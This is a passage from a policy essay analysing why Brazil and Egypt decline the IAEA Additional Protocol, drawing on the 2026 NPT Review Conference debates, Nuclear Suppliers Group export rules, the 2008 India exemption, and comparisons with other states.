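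Article VI requires states to negotiate in good faith, so numbers are not the legal test either. Scott Sagan, another political scientist, suggests judging compliance by governments' commitments at earlier Review Conferences and the expectations these justified. The record is poor by that standard. In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals and agreed to thirteen practical steps. Kimball reports that no nuclear-armed states were negotiating limits with one another in 2026. At that year's Review Conference, the five had every passage removed that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations or even to pursue discussions urgently. That left only a call for "constructive dialogue", in a document the conference never adopted.

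The American delegation said in closing, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty." Rauf takes this as a deliberate rejection of the disarmament half of the bargain. It could also be a blunt statement of priorities, but it will do little to reassure Brazil. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association and campaigns for disarmament, concludes that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to comply with Article VI. A reader can accept premise 3 as a description of 2026 without fully accepting Kimball's conclusion. The premise would have been more debatable in 2010, when the United States and Russia had just signed New START.

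Egypt bears some of the blame for the stalemate. Knopf considers ratification of the nuclear test-ban treaty an especially strong signal the United States could send, but Egypt has not ratified the treaty either.

### Neighbours, conditions and armed states

Critics object that the protocol mainly protects countries other than the nuclear powers. If a state secretly built a bomb, its neighbours would be in danger long before the United States. Christopher Ford, a former White House official, says proliferation can upset a region's military balance, make aggression easier and push other states towards weapons of their own. The UAE (2025), which has no nuclear weapons, calls the protocol "indispensable" for credible assurance that a state is not hiding nuclear work. On this view, Brazil and Egypt are withholding reassurance from countries that have not wronged them.

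Brazil has a good reply, because Argentina, the neighbour with most reason to worry, has no protocol either and is content with ABACC. Egypt can reply that the region's insecurity comes mainly from Israel, whose refusal to join the NPT perpetuates "a dangerous imbalance in the region", as Egypt told the United Nations in a submission. This reply is weaker, because Israel's arsenal would not make a hidden Egyptian programme any less dangerous to Jordan or the UAE.

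The fairness version is open to the same objection because it compares Brazil and Egypt only with states that have nuclear weapons or are outside the treaty. About 140 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements have accepted the protocol, though they have waited just as long for disarmament. Brazil and Egypt benefit from the assurance those states provide but give less in return. Even if nuclear powers have lost the standing to ask for more inspections, a state such as the UAE, which has accepted the protocol itself, still has it.

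A second criticism is that Article III, on safeguards, does not depend on Article VI, on disarmament. Nothing in the NPT lets a state suspend its safeguards because disarmament is slow. Egypt told the 2026 conference that the duty to disarm is unconditional (Egypt's statement to the committee on disarmament), so a critic can fairly ask why accepting inspections should be conditional.

This criticism is wrong to some extent, because neither country has suspended any obligation. Both comply with their comprehensive safeguards agreements and refuse only an additional measure. They can also cite the legal scholar Daniel Joyner, who regards the articles on peaceful uses and disarmament as what the non-nuclear-weapon states were promised in return for joining the treaty, and would give those articles equal weight with the rest. That is a reasonable ground for declining to add to one side of the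 bargain while the other remains unfulfilled. The criticism regains some force if the protocol is just a better check on a promise already made in Article III, because refusing it until others disarm would then come close to making part of that article conditional.

Tannenwald accepts that safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states are mainly symbolic, and demanding equal inspections of states that openly have nuclear weapons may also seem pointless. But she notes that the treaty banning chemical weapons puts all its members under the same prohibitions and verification procedures, and that no institution monitors nuclear disarmament as the IAEA monitors non-proliferation.

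Brazil and Egypt want the nuclear-weapon states to account for their own disarmament promise, which is a more sensible request than identical inspections. Brazil (2026) called for regular, comparable reports on arsenals, doctrines, modernisation and fissile material, and it worked with Norway to set up a UN group of experts on verifying disarmament. Egypt asked for reports in a standard format that the other parties could question, and for IAEA safeguards on material from dismantled warheads.

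The last of these would give inspectors real work. Suppose that a nuclear-weapon state took apart 500 warheads containing 4 kg of plutonium each and put the plutonium in a sealed store:

500 × 4 kg = 2,000 kg, or 250 significant quantities of 8 kg

Inspectors could confirm every year that the state had not put any of the material back into weapons. They could not tell how many warheads it still had, or whether it was making new ones from other material. But they would be verifying a step the state had promised, which is roughly what the IAEA does in Brazil. The five nuclear-weapon states showed little interest. According to Chatham House, they removed even mild requests for transparency and accountability from the 2026 draft.

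### Whether refusing could bring disarmament closer

The leverage version of the argument has the least evidence behind it. Scholars have mostly studied the opposite effect, whether disarmament by the nuclear powers makes other states more willing to support non-proliferation. They call this the linkage hypothesis. It bears on leverage because the nuclear powers have a reason to disarm in exchange for co-operation only if disarming would increase it.

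*Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf, 2012, *International Security*) reviews the arguments for and against a link between the two. The link might be direct, if a nuclear power's weapons drive another state to want its own, or indirect, if resentment over broken promises to disarm makes states less willing to help enforce nonproliferation rules. Sceptics reply either that other factors drive proliferation, or that disarmament could make it worse, because allies who doubted American protection might build their own bombs.

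Knopf looked for links in five areas: security, bargaining within the treaty, norms, domestic politics and individual psychology. He found that no argument for or against a link held in every case. For example, a state worried about a regional rival may not care about American warheads, but one of India's regional rivals was China, a nuclear-weapon state. He concluded that some link probably exists and varies in strength from case to case.

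In the policy brief based on his article, Knopf calls resentment of unfair treatment the strongest reason to expect a link between disarmament and nonproliferation, and gives the Additional Protocol as an example of the new obligations that states resent. People who feel cheated sometimes refuse to co-operate even when co-operating would serve their interests. This fits Brazil's and Egypt's rhetoric well. But Knopf mainly assessed which arguments are plausible, not how much difference disarmament has made, and he expects the effect to be modest.

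Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, doubts that American nuclear posture has a meaningful effect on non-proliferation. He argues that security, economic and political factors drive states' decisions, and that posture explains little or nothing once these are taken into account. Gartzke and Kroenig had earlier claimed, in introducing a collection of studies, that nuclear postures and policies can have an important independent effect on proliferation, often in unexpected ways. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the collection also covered policies such as promises to defend allies, which can matter even if the size of the American arsenal does not.

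Both sides can find support in the 1990s, because too much happened at once to isolate the effect of the deep cuts the United States and Russia made to their nuclear arsenals. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan's network sold nuclear technology on the black market. Yet in the same decade the NPT's members extended it indefinitely, the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol and exporters tightened their controls (War on the Rocks, in the original version of an essay by Adam Scheinman). Scheinman (2021) observes that the number of nuclear-armed states was about the same as thirty years earlier, and that scholars credit many causes, including great-power co-operation and American security guarantees.

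Even if Knopf is right, refusing inspections would not necessarily bring about disarmament. The refusal would have to harm the nuclear-weapon states more than giving up their weapons would, and it seems to do them very little harm. They would like Brazil and Egypt to sign and have made some diplomatic effort to persuade them. But the United States is replacing its entire nuclear force mainly with Russia and China in mind, and is unlikely to stop in return for inspectors' access to Brazilian workshops. Brazil and Egypt also haven't said what they would accept in return for signing.

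Pressure of this kind has won a concession once, in 1995. A study by Cecilia Albin, which Tannenwald summarises, found that Arab states would not have let the NPT's extension pass without a vote if there had been no resolution on the Middle East. Although the nuclear powers badly wanted the extension and had a deadline to meet, the Arab states got only the resolution and not an Israeli signature. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of American policy and the extension, finds that the end of the Cold War let the United States entrench rules that many considered unjust, without the compromises one might have expected. Brazil and Egypt have much less to bargain with now, because the protocol has no deadline and most of the states that matter have already signed it.

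A defender could answer that Brazil and Egypt should not have to show results before they object to unfair treatment. That is reasonable, but a defender who says this is relying on fairness and no longer claiming that refusal gives the two countries leverage.

### The bombing of inspected sites

Since 2025, Brazil and Egypt have also had reason to ask what a state gains by letting inspectors in. Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 hit inspected Iranian sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and more strikes followed between February and April 2026, according to Rauf. The attacks also damaged verification, because the IAEA lost track of nuclear material it had been monitoring.

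Brazil told the 2026 conference that such attacks "undermine confidence in international verification". Egypt's opening statement discussed only the danger to people, the environment and international security, but its delegation later made much the same point as Brazil's. Neither government has given the attacks as its reason for refusing the protocol. The Russian Mission to the UN's *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov* uses stronger language than either, calling the attacks a "severe blow" to the non-proliferation regime.

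This becomes an argument against signing only with an added premise about what states expect from inspections. A state that accepts inspections gives up some secrecy and expects to be safer because inspectors can vouch for its peaceful intentions. If other states bomb inspected sites anyway, the state has given up the secrecy for nothing. It may even have helped an attacker, if the fuller list of sites that the protocol requires leaked. The IAEA keeps such information confidential, but a cautious government might not want to depend on that.

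The American account of Iran supports the opposite conclusion. According to WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation, the United States said at the opening of the 2026 conference that Iran had repeatedly lied about its nuclear programme and that its non-compliance should bar it from holding office there. Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the UAE supported the objection. If suspicion put Iran at risk, more openness might have made it safer. Iran had stopped applying its protocol in 2021, four years before the first strikes. The matter is hard to settle from one case, particularly since nobody knows whether fuller inspections would have changed Israeli or American minds.

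The argument also fits neither country well. Brazil has workshops that a protocol would require it to list, but no obvious enemy likely to bomb them. Egypt borders a more plausible attacker, but its largest nuclear site, El Dabaa, is a construction project whose location is already public. Well over a hundred states have accepted the protocol even though Israel destroyed an inspected Iraqi reactor in 1981.

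The attacks do strengthen the fairness complaint in one respect, because the two countries that carried them out were a nuclear-weapon state and a state outside the NPT, the kinds of state that Brazil and Egypt accuse of escaping the rules. But the attacks most directly support the case for a binding ban on attacking inspected sites, which governments could agree on without any state giving up nuclear weapons or refusing inspections.

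## How the protocol stayed voluntary

Supporters of the Additional Protocol want every non-nuclear-weapon state to have one, and have looked for ways to achieve this without amending the NPT. The treaty's parties could agree in a Review Conference document that the protocol is part of the normal standard of verification, or exporters could sell nuclear goods only to states that have one. Both approaches depend on bodies that decide by consensus. Brazil and Egypt can each block a Review Conference text, and Brazil can also block decisions in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where exporting states agree on common conditions for nuclear sales.

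### What is at stake in the word "standard"

A conference document can affect how governments read the NPT, even though it cannot force a state to sign a protocol. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later agreements among its parties about its meaning. If all the parties agreed that the safeguards required by Article III of the NPT now included a protocol, Brazil and Egypt would find it hard to argue that they had done everything the article requires.

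If Article III were read to require the protocol, nuclear exports could also depend on it, because the article makes the same safeguards a condition of export. Russia could not then lawfully supply fuel to the reactors at El Dabaa until Egypt had a protocol. Governments rarely take the argument that far, but it helps explain why diplomats argue over single words.

The European Union came close to this reading on 4 May 2026. Its delegate told the Review Conference's committee on non-proliferation that the two agreements together "represent the current IAEA verification standard under Article III", according to the United Nations' *(Main Committee II) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting. Germany called the comprehensive agreement alone "the bare minimum". New Zealand, which belongs to the New Agenda Coalition with Brazil and Egypt,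 called the pair the global standard.

Indonesia spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, Libya for the Arab Group and Nigeria for the African Group. Each said that the universal standard was the comprehensive safeguards agreement, and Libya added that joining the protocol was voluntary and a sovereign decision. All three countries, like many members of their groups, have protocols in force, so they were defending a right to refuse that they have chosen not to use.

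A group statement has to be acceptable to the most reluctant members, so it does not show how many governments share Egypt's objection to signing. The United Arab Emirates, for example, belongs to the Arab Group but considers the protocol indispensable.

### From the 2010 document to the drafts of May 2026

The 2010 Review Conference was the last to agree a final document. The document describes concluding a protocol as each state's sovereign decision, though that sentence does not use the word "voluntary". It also attributes to numerous states, rather than to the conference as a whole, the view that the protocol's measures are an integral part of the IAEA's safeguards system. Both passages are in the review section, for which the conference president took responsibility. In the separate action plan, which the parties negotiated and agreed, Action 28 encourages states without protocols to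 conclude them as soon as possible. Action 30 looks forward to universal application of comprehensive safeguards and protocols once nuclear weapons have been completely eliminated.

Egypt and its critics can each quote the part of the text that supports their position. Action 30 is about safeguards in nuclear-weapon states, and "universal" includes those states. The most natural reading is that other states should conclude protocols now and that the five nuclear-weapon states should come under the same rules once they have disarmed. Still, the wording seems to put the protocol after disarmament, as Brazil did in its 2008 defence strategy.

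In its resolutions on safeguards, the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of all member states, also calls the decision to accept a protocol sovereign. The resolutions add that for a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, the measures in both are "the enhanced verification standard for that State". The words "for that State" limit the standard to states that have already accepted the protocol, so a state without one does not fall below it.

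In 2026 the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, borrowed from this formula. He circulated a 13-page first draft on 6 May, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an unofficial comparison posted online, reports that this draft called the decision "sovereign" and that the first revision, of 13 May, changed this to "voluntary, sovereign". The comparison warns that it is unverified. Delegates quoted both "voluntary" and the phrase about the enhanced standard when they asked for changes to the second revision on 18 May, which confirms the later wording. The comparison is still the only evidence that the first draft lacked "voluntary".

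| Text | The decision to conclude a protocol | What it calls the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 Final Document | Sovereign | Does not call the protocol a standard |
| IAEA General Conference resolutions | Sovereign | Both agreements, for a state that has both |
| First draft, 6 May 2026 (unofficial comparison) | Sovereign | Both agreements, for a state that has both |
| First revision, 13 May (unofficial comparison) | Voluntary, sovereign | Both agreements, for a state that has both |
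| Second revision, debated 18 May | Voluntary, sovereign | Both agreements, for a state that has both |

The United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 18 May, records delegates arguing over the word "voluntary" in these paragraphs. Japan pointed out that the General Conference's wording did not contain the word and said that the president could not pick only the parts he liked. France and Australia also wanted to delete it, arguing that "sovereign" made it redundant.

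I doubt that "voluntary" is redundant. "Sovereign" means that the state decides, and "voluntary" adds that it has no duty to decide in favour. Joining the NPT is also a sovereign decision, but the treaty's members still call on Israel to join. If "voluntary" added nothing, France would have had little reason to remove it and Brazil little reason to defend it.

Brazil wanted a single paragraph on the protocol, beginning with its voluntary and sovereign nature. Its delegate argued that language from the IAEA's General Conference could not simply be moved into the NPT, because the two bodies work within different legal limits. Argentina agreed, and Egypt made a similar proposal on behalf of the Arab Group. Both Brazil and Egypt wanted to delete the next paragraph, which encouraged states to conclude protocols as soon as possible. As they described the change, the text would no longer have included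 that encouragement, which both countries had accepted in 2010.

Egypt also asked for the deletion of the statement that comprehensive agreements had provided only "a limited level" of assurance about undeclared material. It objected to comparing one agreement with another. Saudi Arabia feared the statement would give the impression that a comprehensive agreement was not enough. The 2010 document contains nearly the same statement, which accurately describes what inspectors can conclude without a protocol. Egypt's real difficulty is that this description can be read as a reason to sign one.

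Russia went further and wanted to remove the reference to undeclared material altogether. Its delegate said that the IAEA had no "policing functions" when the NPT was created and gained them later through the protocols. This supports the view that the protocol is a new duty. The position also suits Russia's interests, since it sells reactors to a state that has no protocol.

Supporters of the protocol wanted the text to endorse it more strongly. France proposed adding that only the two agreements together allow the IAEA to draw the broader conclusion. That is correct under the IAEA's current practice, but Brazil and Egypt rejected the proposal because France had taken the words from an IAEA glossary that member states had never agreed to. Britain wanted the conference to welcome the fact that a large majority of parties had concluded protocols, and Japan wanted to call them "essential" instead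 of "very important".

Cameroon said that the term "enhanced verification standard" could make the protocol look like a condition for nuclear co-operation, or even an implicit obligation, and suggested calling the two agreements a "comprehensive verification framework" instead. Mexico, a member of the New Agenda Coalition like Brazil and Egypt, thought the draft was clear enough, and Austria was willing to keep it as a compromise. Their willingness to accept it suggests that agreement on the protocol was within reach, but the meeting ended before the delegates reached one.

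### Why the conference ended without a text

When the 18 May session closed, Viet had four days left to get through about 80 more paragraphs. By the third revision, he had cut the document from 93 operative paragraphs to 45, according to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026). The fifth and last version was eight pages long.

The 2026 NPT Review Conference failed mainly over Iran. One paragraph of the draft was still in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, and it included the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats as saying that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept that language and objected that an earlier passage about the attacks on its inspected facilities had been removed.

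The American delegate said afterwards that his government had been ready to join a consensus and that Iran had held the other members "hostage". But the president said that no state had blocked consensus, because he had seen that there was none and had not put the document forward. He called the wording on Iran "a very important reason" but also mentioned difficulties in other sections. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an account of the last day, thinks that several other disputes could also have prevented agreement on the text, and that by then many of the treaty's usual supporters hardly cared whether such a weak document passed. None of these accounts names the Additional Protocol as a cause of the failure.

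When the conference ended without consensus, Brazil and Egypt lost a chance to have the nuclear-weapon states questioned about their national reports. The third revision of the draft would have given each of those states a session for this, with other parties sending questions in advance. The final draft limited the sessions to the next review cycle and to a "private plenary", but they were still a step towards the accountability that both countries had asked for. On the last afternoon the United States, supported by Japan, proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), Russia and China objected to taking one part out of the package, and the proposal lapsed.

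The next Review Conference is in 2031. Until then the 2010 document remains the latest agreed text on the protocol.

### What exporters require

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Its members agree on guidelines, and each applies them through its own export licences. Since 1992 the guidelines have required comprehensive safeguards for sales of reactors, fuel and other specialised nuclear goods to non-nuclear-weapon states. Brazil and Egypt both meet this condition, which the NPT's parties endorsed for new supply arrangements when they extended the treaty in 1995.

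In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that, from the following year, only states that had signed an Additional Protocol should be able to import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes. That June the G8 leaders said that the protocol should become an essential standard for nuclear supply, and they aimed to change the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines by the end of 2005. The group never agreed to a general rule of this kind. Any member could refuse, and Brazil had been a member since 1996. The proposal was also a little awkward for the United States, whose own protocol did not take effect until 2009.

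Only a rule for the most sensitive technology survived. In June 2011, at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, the group agreed on criteria for selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, equipment and know-how. The buyer must be an NPT party in full compliance with its safeguards obligations. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force or, until then, be carrying out suitable safeguards with the IAEA that include "a regional accounting and control arrangement" approved by the IAEA's Board.

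Only Brazil and Argentina need that alternative, and they qualify for it through ABACC, their joint inspectorate. The European Union also has a regional system, but its members already have protocols. The words "pending this" imply that a protocol should come eventually, though the group set no date. Brazil therefore accepted in principle that the protocol was the normal requirement, in return for an exception that could last indefinitely.

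Egypt has neither an Additional Protocol nor a regional inspectorate, so suppliers that follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines should not sell it enrichment or reprocessing technology. Egypt is not a member of the group and had no say in the rule. In theory it could set up a regional inspectorate with its neighbours, but this would be difficult because the obvious partner is Israel.

For power reactors, suppliers may set stricter conditions. The United States and the UAE agreed in 2009 that the UAE would have a protocol in force before it received American nuclear exports. Since 2005, Australia has required one from non-nuclear-weapon states that want to buy its uranium. At the 2026 conference, Costa Rica urged suppliers to make the highest safeguards standards a condition of export, while Libya, speaking for the Arab Group, objected to any condition beyond a buyer's existing legal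 duties.

A supplier that makes the protocol a condition of sale mainly loses the sale if another supplier doesn't require it. Russia's contract for El Dabaa is the clearest case. In 2022 South Korea's state nuclear company won a contract worth more than US$2 billion to build the turbine halls and other structures there, yet South Korea told the 2026 conference that every party should bring a protocol into force without delay. South Korea broke no rule, because ordinary turbines are outside the group's nuclear controls.

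### The exemption for India

Suppliers' treatment of India made a universal condition harder to defend. From 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines barred most nuclear sales to India because it does not accept comprehensive safeguards. On 6 September 2008, after strong American lobbying, the group exempted India, allowing members to sell it reactors and fuel for civilian plants under safeguards.

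In return, India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards, conclude an Additional Protocol, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and not spread enrichment technology to states that lacked it. Supporters argued that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before and that isolation had not persuaded India to disarm. Both points are fair, but India did not have to stop making bombs, and its protocol is much narrower than the one Brazil and Egypt would have to sign.

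Safeguards on imported uranium do not remove the problem, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose that a country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and needs all of it for electricity. It then begins to import 300 tonnes, which it may use only in inspected power reactors:

400 tonnes mined + 300 imported − 400 used for electricity = 300 tonnes free for other uses

Even if inspectors accounted for every kilogram of the imported uranium, the country could still use 300 tonnes of its own for weapons. Whether India has taken much advantage of this is uncertain, because its military stocks are secret and its weapons programme needs far less uranium than its power stations.

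The table shows how the guidelines treat each buyer. It leaves aside the other criteria that a sale would have to meet.

| Buyer | Power reactors and fuel | Enrichment and reprocessing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Allowed | Allowed while ABACC stands in for a protocol |
| Egypt | Allowed | Not allowed without a protocol |
| India | Allowed for civilian plants since 2008 | Not allowed, because it is outside the NPT |
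| Israel and Pakistan | Generally not allowed | Not allowed, because they are outside the NPT |

China has nevertheless built reactors in Pakistan. It says the deals follow from commitments it made before joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, but other members have disputed this.

Egypt has good reason to complain. It joined the NPT and put all its declared material under safeguards, while India did neither and gained access to most of the same nuclear market. Australia's policy has the same flaw, since Australia demands a full protocol from non-nuclear-weapon states but agreed in 2014 to sell uranium to India. In May 2026 the Arab Group said it was concerned about any further attempt to exempt a state outside the NPT, evidently with Israel in mind.

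Brazil is in a weaker position to object because it consented to the 2008 exemption, which needed the approval of every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Ireland and New Zealand, its partners in the New Agenda Coalition, were among the last to drop their objections.

### What refusal has cost

Refusing the protocol seems to have done little harm to Brazil's nuclear trade. Its two power reactors have kept running, and it has bought enriched uranium abroad, including from Russia, to supplement what Resende produces. In 2016 it exported low-enriched uranium to Argentina for a small reactor. A third power reactor, Angra 3, has been unfinished for decades, but a lack of money and a corruption investigation explain the delay better than safeguards do. Australia's condition hardly affects Brazil, which has large uranium reserves of its own.

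The measurable disadvantage for Brazil is probably extra inspections, because it cannot qualify for integrated safeguards without a protocol. It is unclear how many of its roughly 60 inspections a year Brazil would avoid by signing, because ABACC would presumably continue its own. Refusing may also weaken Brazil's position in the talks on its submarine, where it can offer less assurance than Australia or South Korea. If the IAEA asks for more intrusive checks on the submarine's fuel as a result, that would be the most serious consequence so far, but too little about the talks is public to tell.

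Neither country has lost much diplomatic standing. Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian, headed the IAEA when Egypt announced its refusal in 2007, and Rafael Grossi of Argentina, which also has no protocol, has led it since 2019. Neither man represented his government in the post, so this is only weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that Egypt negotiated for the whole Arab Group in May 2026, including members that have signed the protocol. After the conference failed, Flatoff and Kimball report, Ireland issued a statement on behalf of the New Agenda Coalition that criticised the nuclear-weapon states for inflexibility. Brazil and Egypt joined the statement alongside four countries that have protocols in force.

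Egypt's refusal probably narrowed its choice of suppliers, given the conditions that the United States, Canada and France had set. The refusal does not explain all of the fifteen years between the announcement of the power programme and the start of construction. The 2011 revolution intervened, and in early 2012 local residents occupied the site in a dispute over land. Russia also offered a loan of up to US$25 billion to cover 85 per cent of the cost, which Western companies might not have matched even if Egypt had signed the protocol.

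A buyer with several possible sellers usually gets better terms than a buyer with one. Egypt now depends on one country, Russia, for its reactors, most of the money and the first years of fuel, and Russia has been under heavy Western sanctions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Nobody has published a comparison of the offers that would show how much of this dependence Egypt could have avoided by signing the protocol.

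## Whether inequality explains the refusals

Refusing the protocol has harmed Brazil little and perhaps limited Egypt's choice of suppliers, so either government could keep refusing for fairly weak reasons. A diplomat who sincerely resents unequal duties would give much the same speech as one who merely finds the complaint useful. Better evidence than speeches comes from how other states with the same complaint behaved, when the two governments changed their positions, and what their officials said in less formal settings.

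### Other possible motives

At least six other motives could explain a refusal. The table shows what one would expect to see if each were the main one.

| Main motive | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| Unequal burdens | Most states with the same complaint refuse too. Refusal softens when the nuclear powers disarm or Israel accepts inspections, and hardens when disarmament goes backwards. |
| Protecting enrichment technology | States with no centrifuge designs to hide sign. A state that has them signs once it can keep them secret from inspectors. |
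| Freedom for the submarine | Resistance grows with the project and eases once the state and the IAEA agree how to verify the fuel. |
| Military and nationalist politics | Disarmament abroad makes little difference, but a change of government or a weaker navy does. |
| A bargaining chip | The government names a price, at least in private, and brings up the protocol when it wants something. |
| A weapons option | The government also resists ordinary inspections, or builds plants that its power stations and other declared projects do not need. |
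| Questions about past work | Refusal eases once the IAEA closes its inquiries. |

Several of these motives can apply at once. For example, a navy that wants to protect its centrifuges is guarding technology and defending its position at home.

The wish to keep a weapons option is a weaker explanation for the refusals than it may appear. Japan has had a protocol in force since December 1999 and enriches uranium, so a government that only wanted the ability to build a bomb one day could sign and keep that ability. It would need to refuse only if it wanted to work in secret. Nobody has produced evidence of a current secret weapons programme in Brazil or Egypt. In 2004, Ambassador Abdenur told a Washington audience that Brazil's only use for nuclear weapons would be "to shoot itself in the foot", the Arms Control Association reported.

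### Critics of the nuclear powers that signed

All six members of the New Agenda Coalition condemn the nuclear-weapon states' record on disarmament, but only Brazil and Egypt lack an Additional Protocol. The table gives the dates from the IAEA's status list of December 2024 and also includes Indonesia and Argentina, which do not belong to the coalition.

| State | Signed | In force | Nuclear industry |
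|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | September 1998 | September 1998 | None |
| Ireland | September 1998 | April 2004 | None |
| South Africa | September 2002 | September 2002 | Two power reactors; a former weapons programme |
| Mexico | March 2004 | March 2011 | Two power reactors |
| Brazil | No | No | Two power reactors, enrichment, a naval reactor under construction |
| Egypt | No | No | Two research reactors, four power reactors under construction |
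| Indonesia | September 1999 | September 1999 | Research reactors |
| Argentina | No | No | Three power reactors, a small enrichment plant |

New Zealand and Ireland signed the Additional Protocol about three months after they helped found the coalition. They evidently saw no contradiction between criticising the nuclear powers and giving inspectors more access.

The coalition is in fact close to the world average. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Six states picked at random would therefore include, on average:

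6 × 137 ÷ 188 = 4.4 states with a protocol

Four of the coalition's six members have signed the protocol. That is far too small a group for a precise comparison, but nothing here suggests that states campaigning for disarmament are much less willing to sign than others.

South Africa is the most awkward case for Brazil. Abdenur had claimed a "special situation" for Brazil because it had given up a weapons programme, but South Africa, which had given up finished bombs, had accepted the full protocol two years before he spoke.

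Indonesia has long been a leading advocate of disarmament in the Non-Aligned Movement, yet it was among the first to bring an Additional Protocol into force. Indonesia, Mexico and New Zealand all consider the protocol "an integral part" of IAEA safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(4) Cooperation with the IAEA* (2023).

A defender of Brazil can fairly reply that signing demanded little of most of these states. New Zealand has no centrifuges to hide, so it could resent the inequality and sign anyway. But this means that how much the protocol would demand of each state better explains who signed than how strongly each objects to inequality.

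Argentina also refuses the protocol, but unlike Brazil it has not publicly made signing conditional on progress toward disarmament by the nuclear powers. It has remained outside the protocol even under President Javier Milei, who has made closeness to the United States central to his foreign policy. Like Brazil, it has home-grown enrichment technology and relies on ABACC. Argentina may also be waiting for Brazil, since a protocol for only one of them would upset the balance between them.

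Technology alone does not explain Brazil's refusal either. Germany and the Netherlands enrich uranium, and South Korea and Australia want nuclear submarines, yet all four have protocols. But Brazil was the only non-nuclear-weapon state where the growth of civilian enrichment depended on the military, as Togzhan Kassenova points out in *Brazil's Nuclear Kaleidoscope* (2014), a study based largely on interviews with Brazilian officials and experts. The navy leases its centrifuges to the state fuel company, which runs them without access to the technology.

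Egypt has no enrichment industry, so other Arab states are a better comparison. According to the IAEA's list, ten of the Arab League's 22 members had an Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024, and Somalia became the eleventh in 2026. Algeria and Tunisia have signed protocols but not brought them into force. Jordan, which borders Israel, brought its protocol into force in July 1998, only fourteen months after the IAEA approved the model text.

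Some of these states had particular reasons to sign. Libya had just given up a secret weapons programme, Iraq was trying to shed Saddam Hussein's legacy, and the UAE wanted American reactors. Still, half of the Arab League has accepted the protocol while supporting Arab demands on Israel, so the grievance over Israel does not by itself lead a state to refuse.

### Before and after New START

If inequality explains the refusals, both governments should have found it easiest to sign around 2000. During the 1990s the United States and Russia cut their strategic stockpiles to levels that Scheinman describes as unseen since the early Cold War, and in 2000 the nuclear-weapon states promised to eliminate their arsenals. Neither Brazil nor Egypt signed the protocol, even though Brazil was willing to take on new commitments in those years. It joined the NPT in 1998, though it had other reasons for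 joining too.

Brazil's later record is almost the reverse of what its argument implies. In 2004, when the Bush administration was stressing the usefulness of nuclear weapons, Brazil said it was carefully studying the protocol. It made disarmament a condition for signing in December 2008, six weeks after Americans elected Barack Obama, who had campaigned on seeking a world without nuclear weapons. Brazil kept that condition even after the United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010 and the NPT's parties agreed an action plan a month later that included steps towards disarmament. In June 2011, four months after New START took effect, Brazil obtained the exception in the Nuclear Suppliers Group that made signing less necessary.

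The submarine programme fits these dates better than inequality does. Brazil hardened its position in its defence strategy the same year it signed the submarine contracts with France. The timing does not prove a connection, because the strategy covered much else and Brazil was also resisting American efforts to make the protocol a condition of nuclear trade.

Kassenova found in interviews that Brazilians who followed disarmament had little enthusiasm for Obama's speech on the subject in Prague in April 2009. A former senior official objected to Obama's pledge to keep a nuclear arsenal for as long as nuclear weapons existed, because he thought it could justify keeping one forever. He also asked how the United States could reconcile reducing its arsenal with spending more on modernisation. The Obama administration had promised that spending to win the Senate's approval of New START, and another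 interviewee, a former diplomat, conceded that the president had no choice.

These objections fit Knopf's point that intentions matter more to such governments than warhead numbers. Brazil's representative Guerreiro told a preparatory meeting for the 2015 Review Conference that his country needed "a temporal horizon with timelines, however flexible". New START reduced deployed weapons but set no date for eliminating them. If Brazil really wanted a timetable, its failure to respond to New START is little evidence of whether it was sincere. But in its written condition Brazil asked only for progress, and by that standard it should at least have reconsidered its refusal.

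Brazil and Egypt did harden one part of their position after disarmament had suffered setbacks. In 2010 both accepted a paragraph encouraging states to conclude protocols, and in May 2026, three months after New START expired, both asked to delete a similar one. This is some of the best evidence that the state of disarmament affects what they will accept. It is not conclusive, because the 2010 document also gave them things they wanted, including the promised Middle East conference for Egypt, and they may have accepted the paragraph in exchange. Brazil also stopped repeating its explicit condition at the 2026 conference, which would be unexpected if setbacks in disarmament were hardening its position.

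Egypt's demand concerns Israel, so American and Russian warheads are the wrong measure for its case. Israel has not joined the NPT or opened Dimona to inspection since the protocol was created, so there has been no chance to see whether Egypt would respond. Egypt has reacted to broken promises, most visibly in April 2013, when its delegation walked out of an NPT meeting in Geneva over the postponed Middle East conference. But it was already refusing the protocol before that conference was promised, and its position did not change after the plan collapsed.

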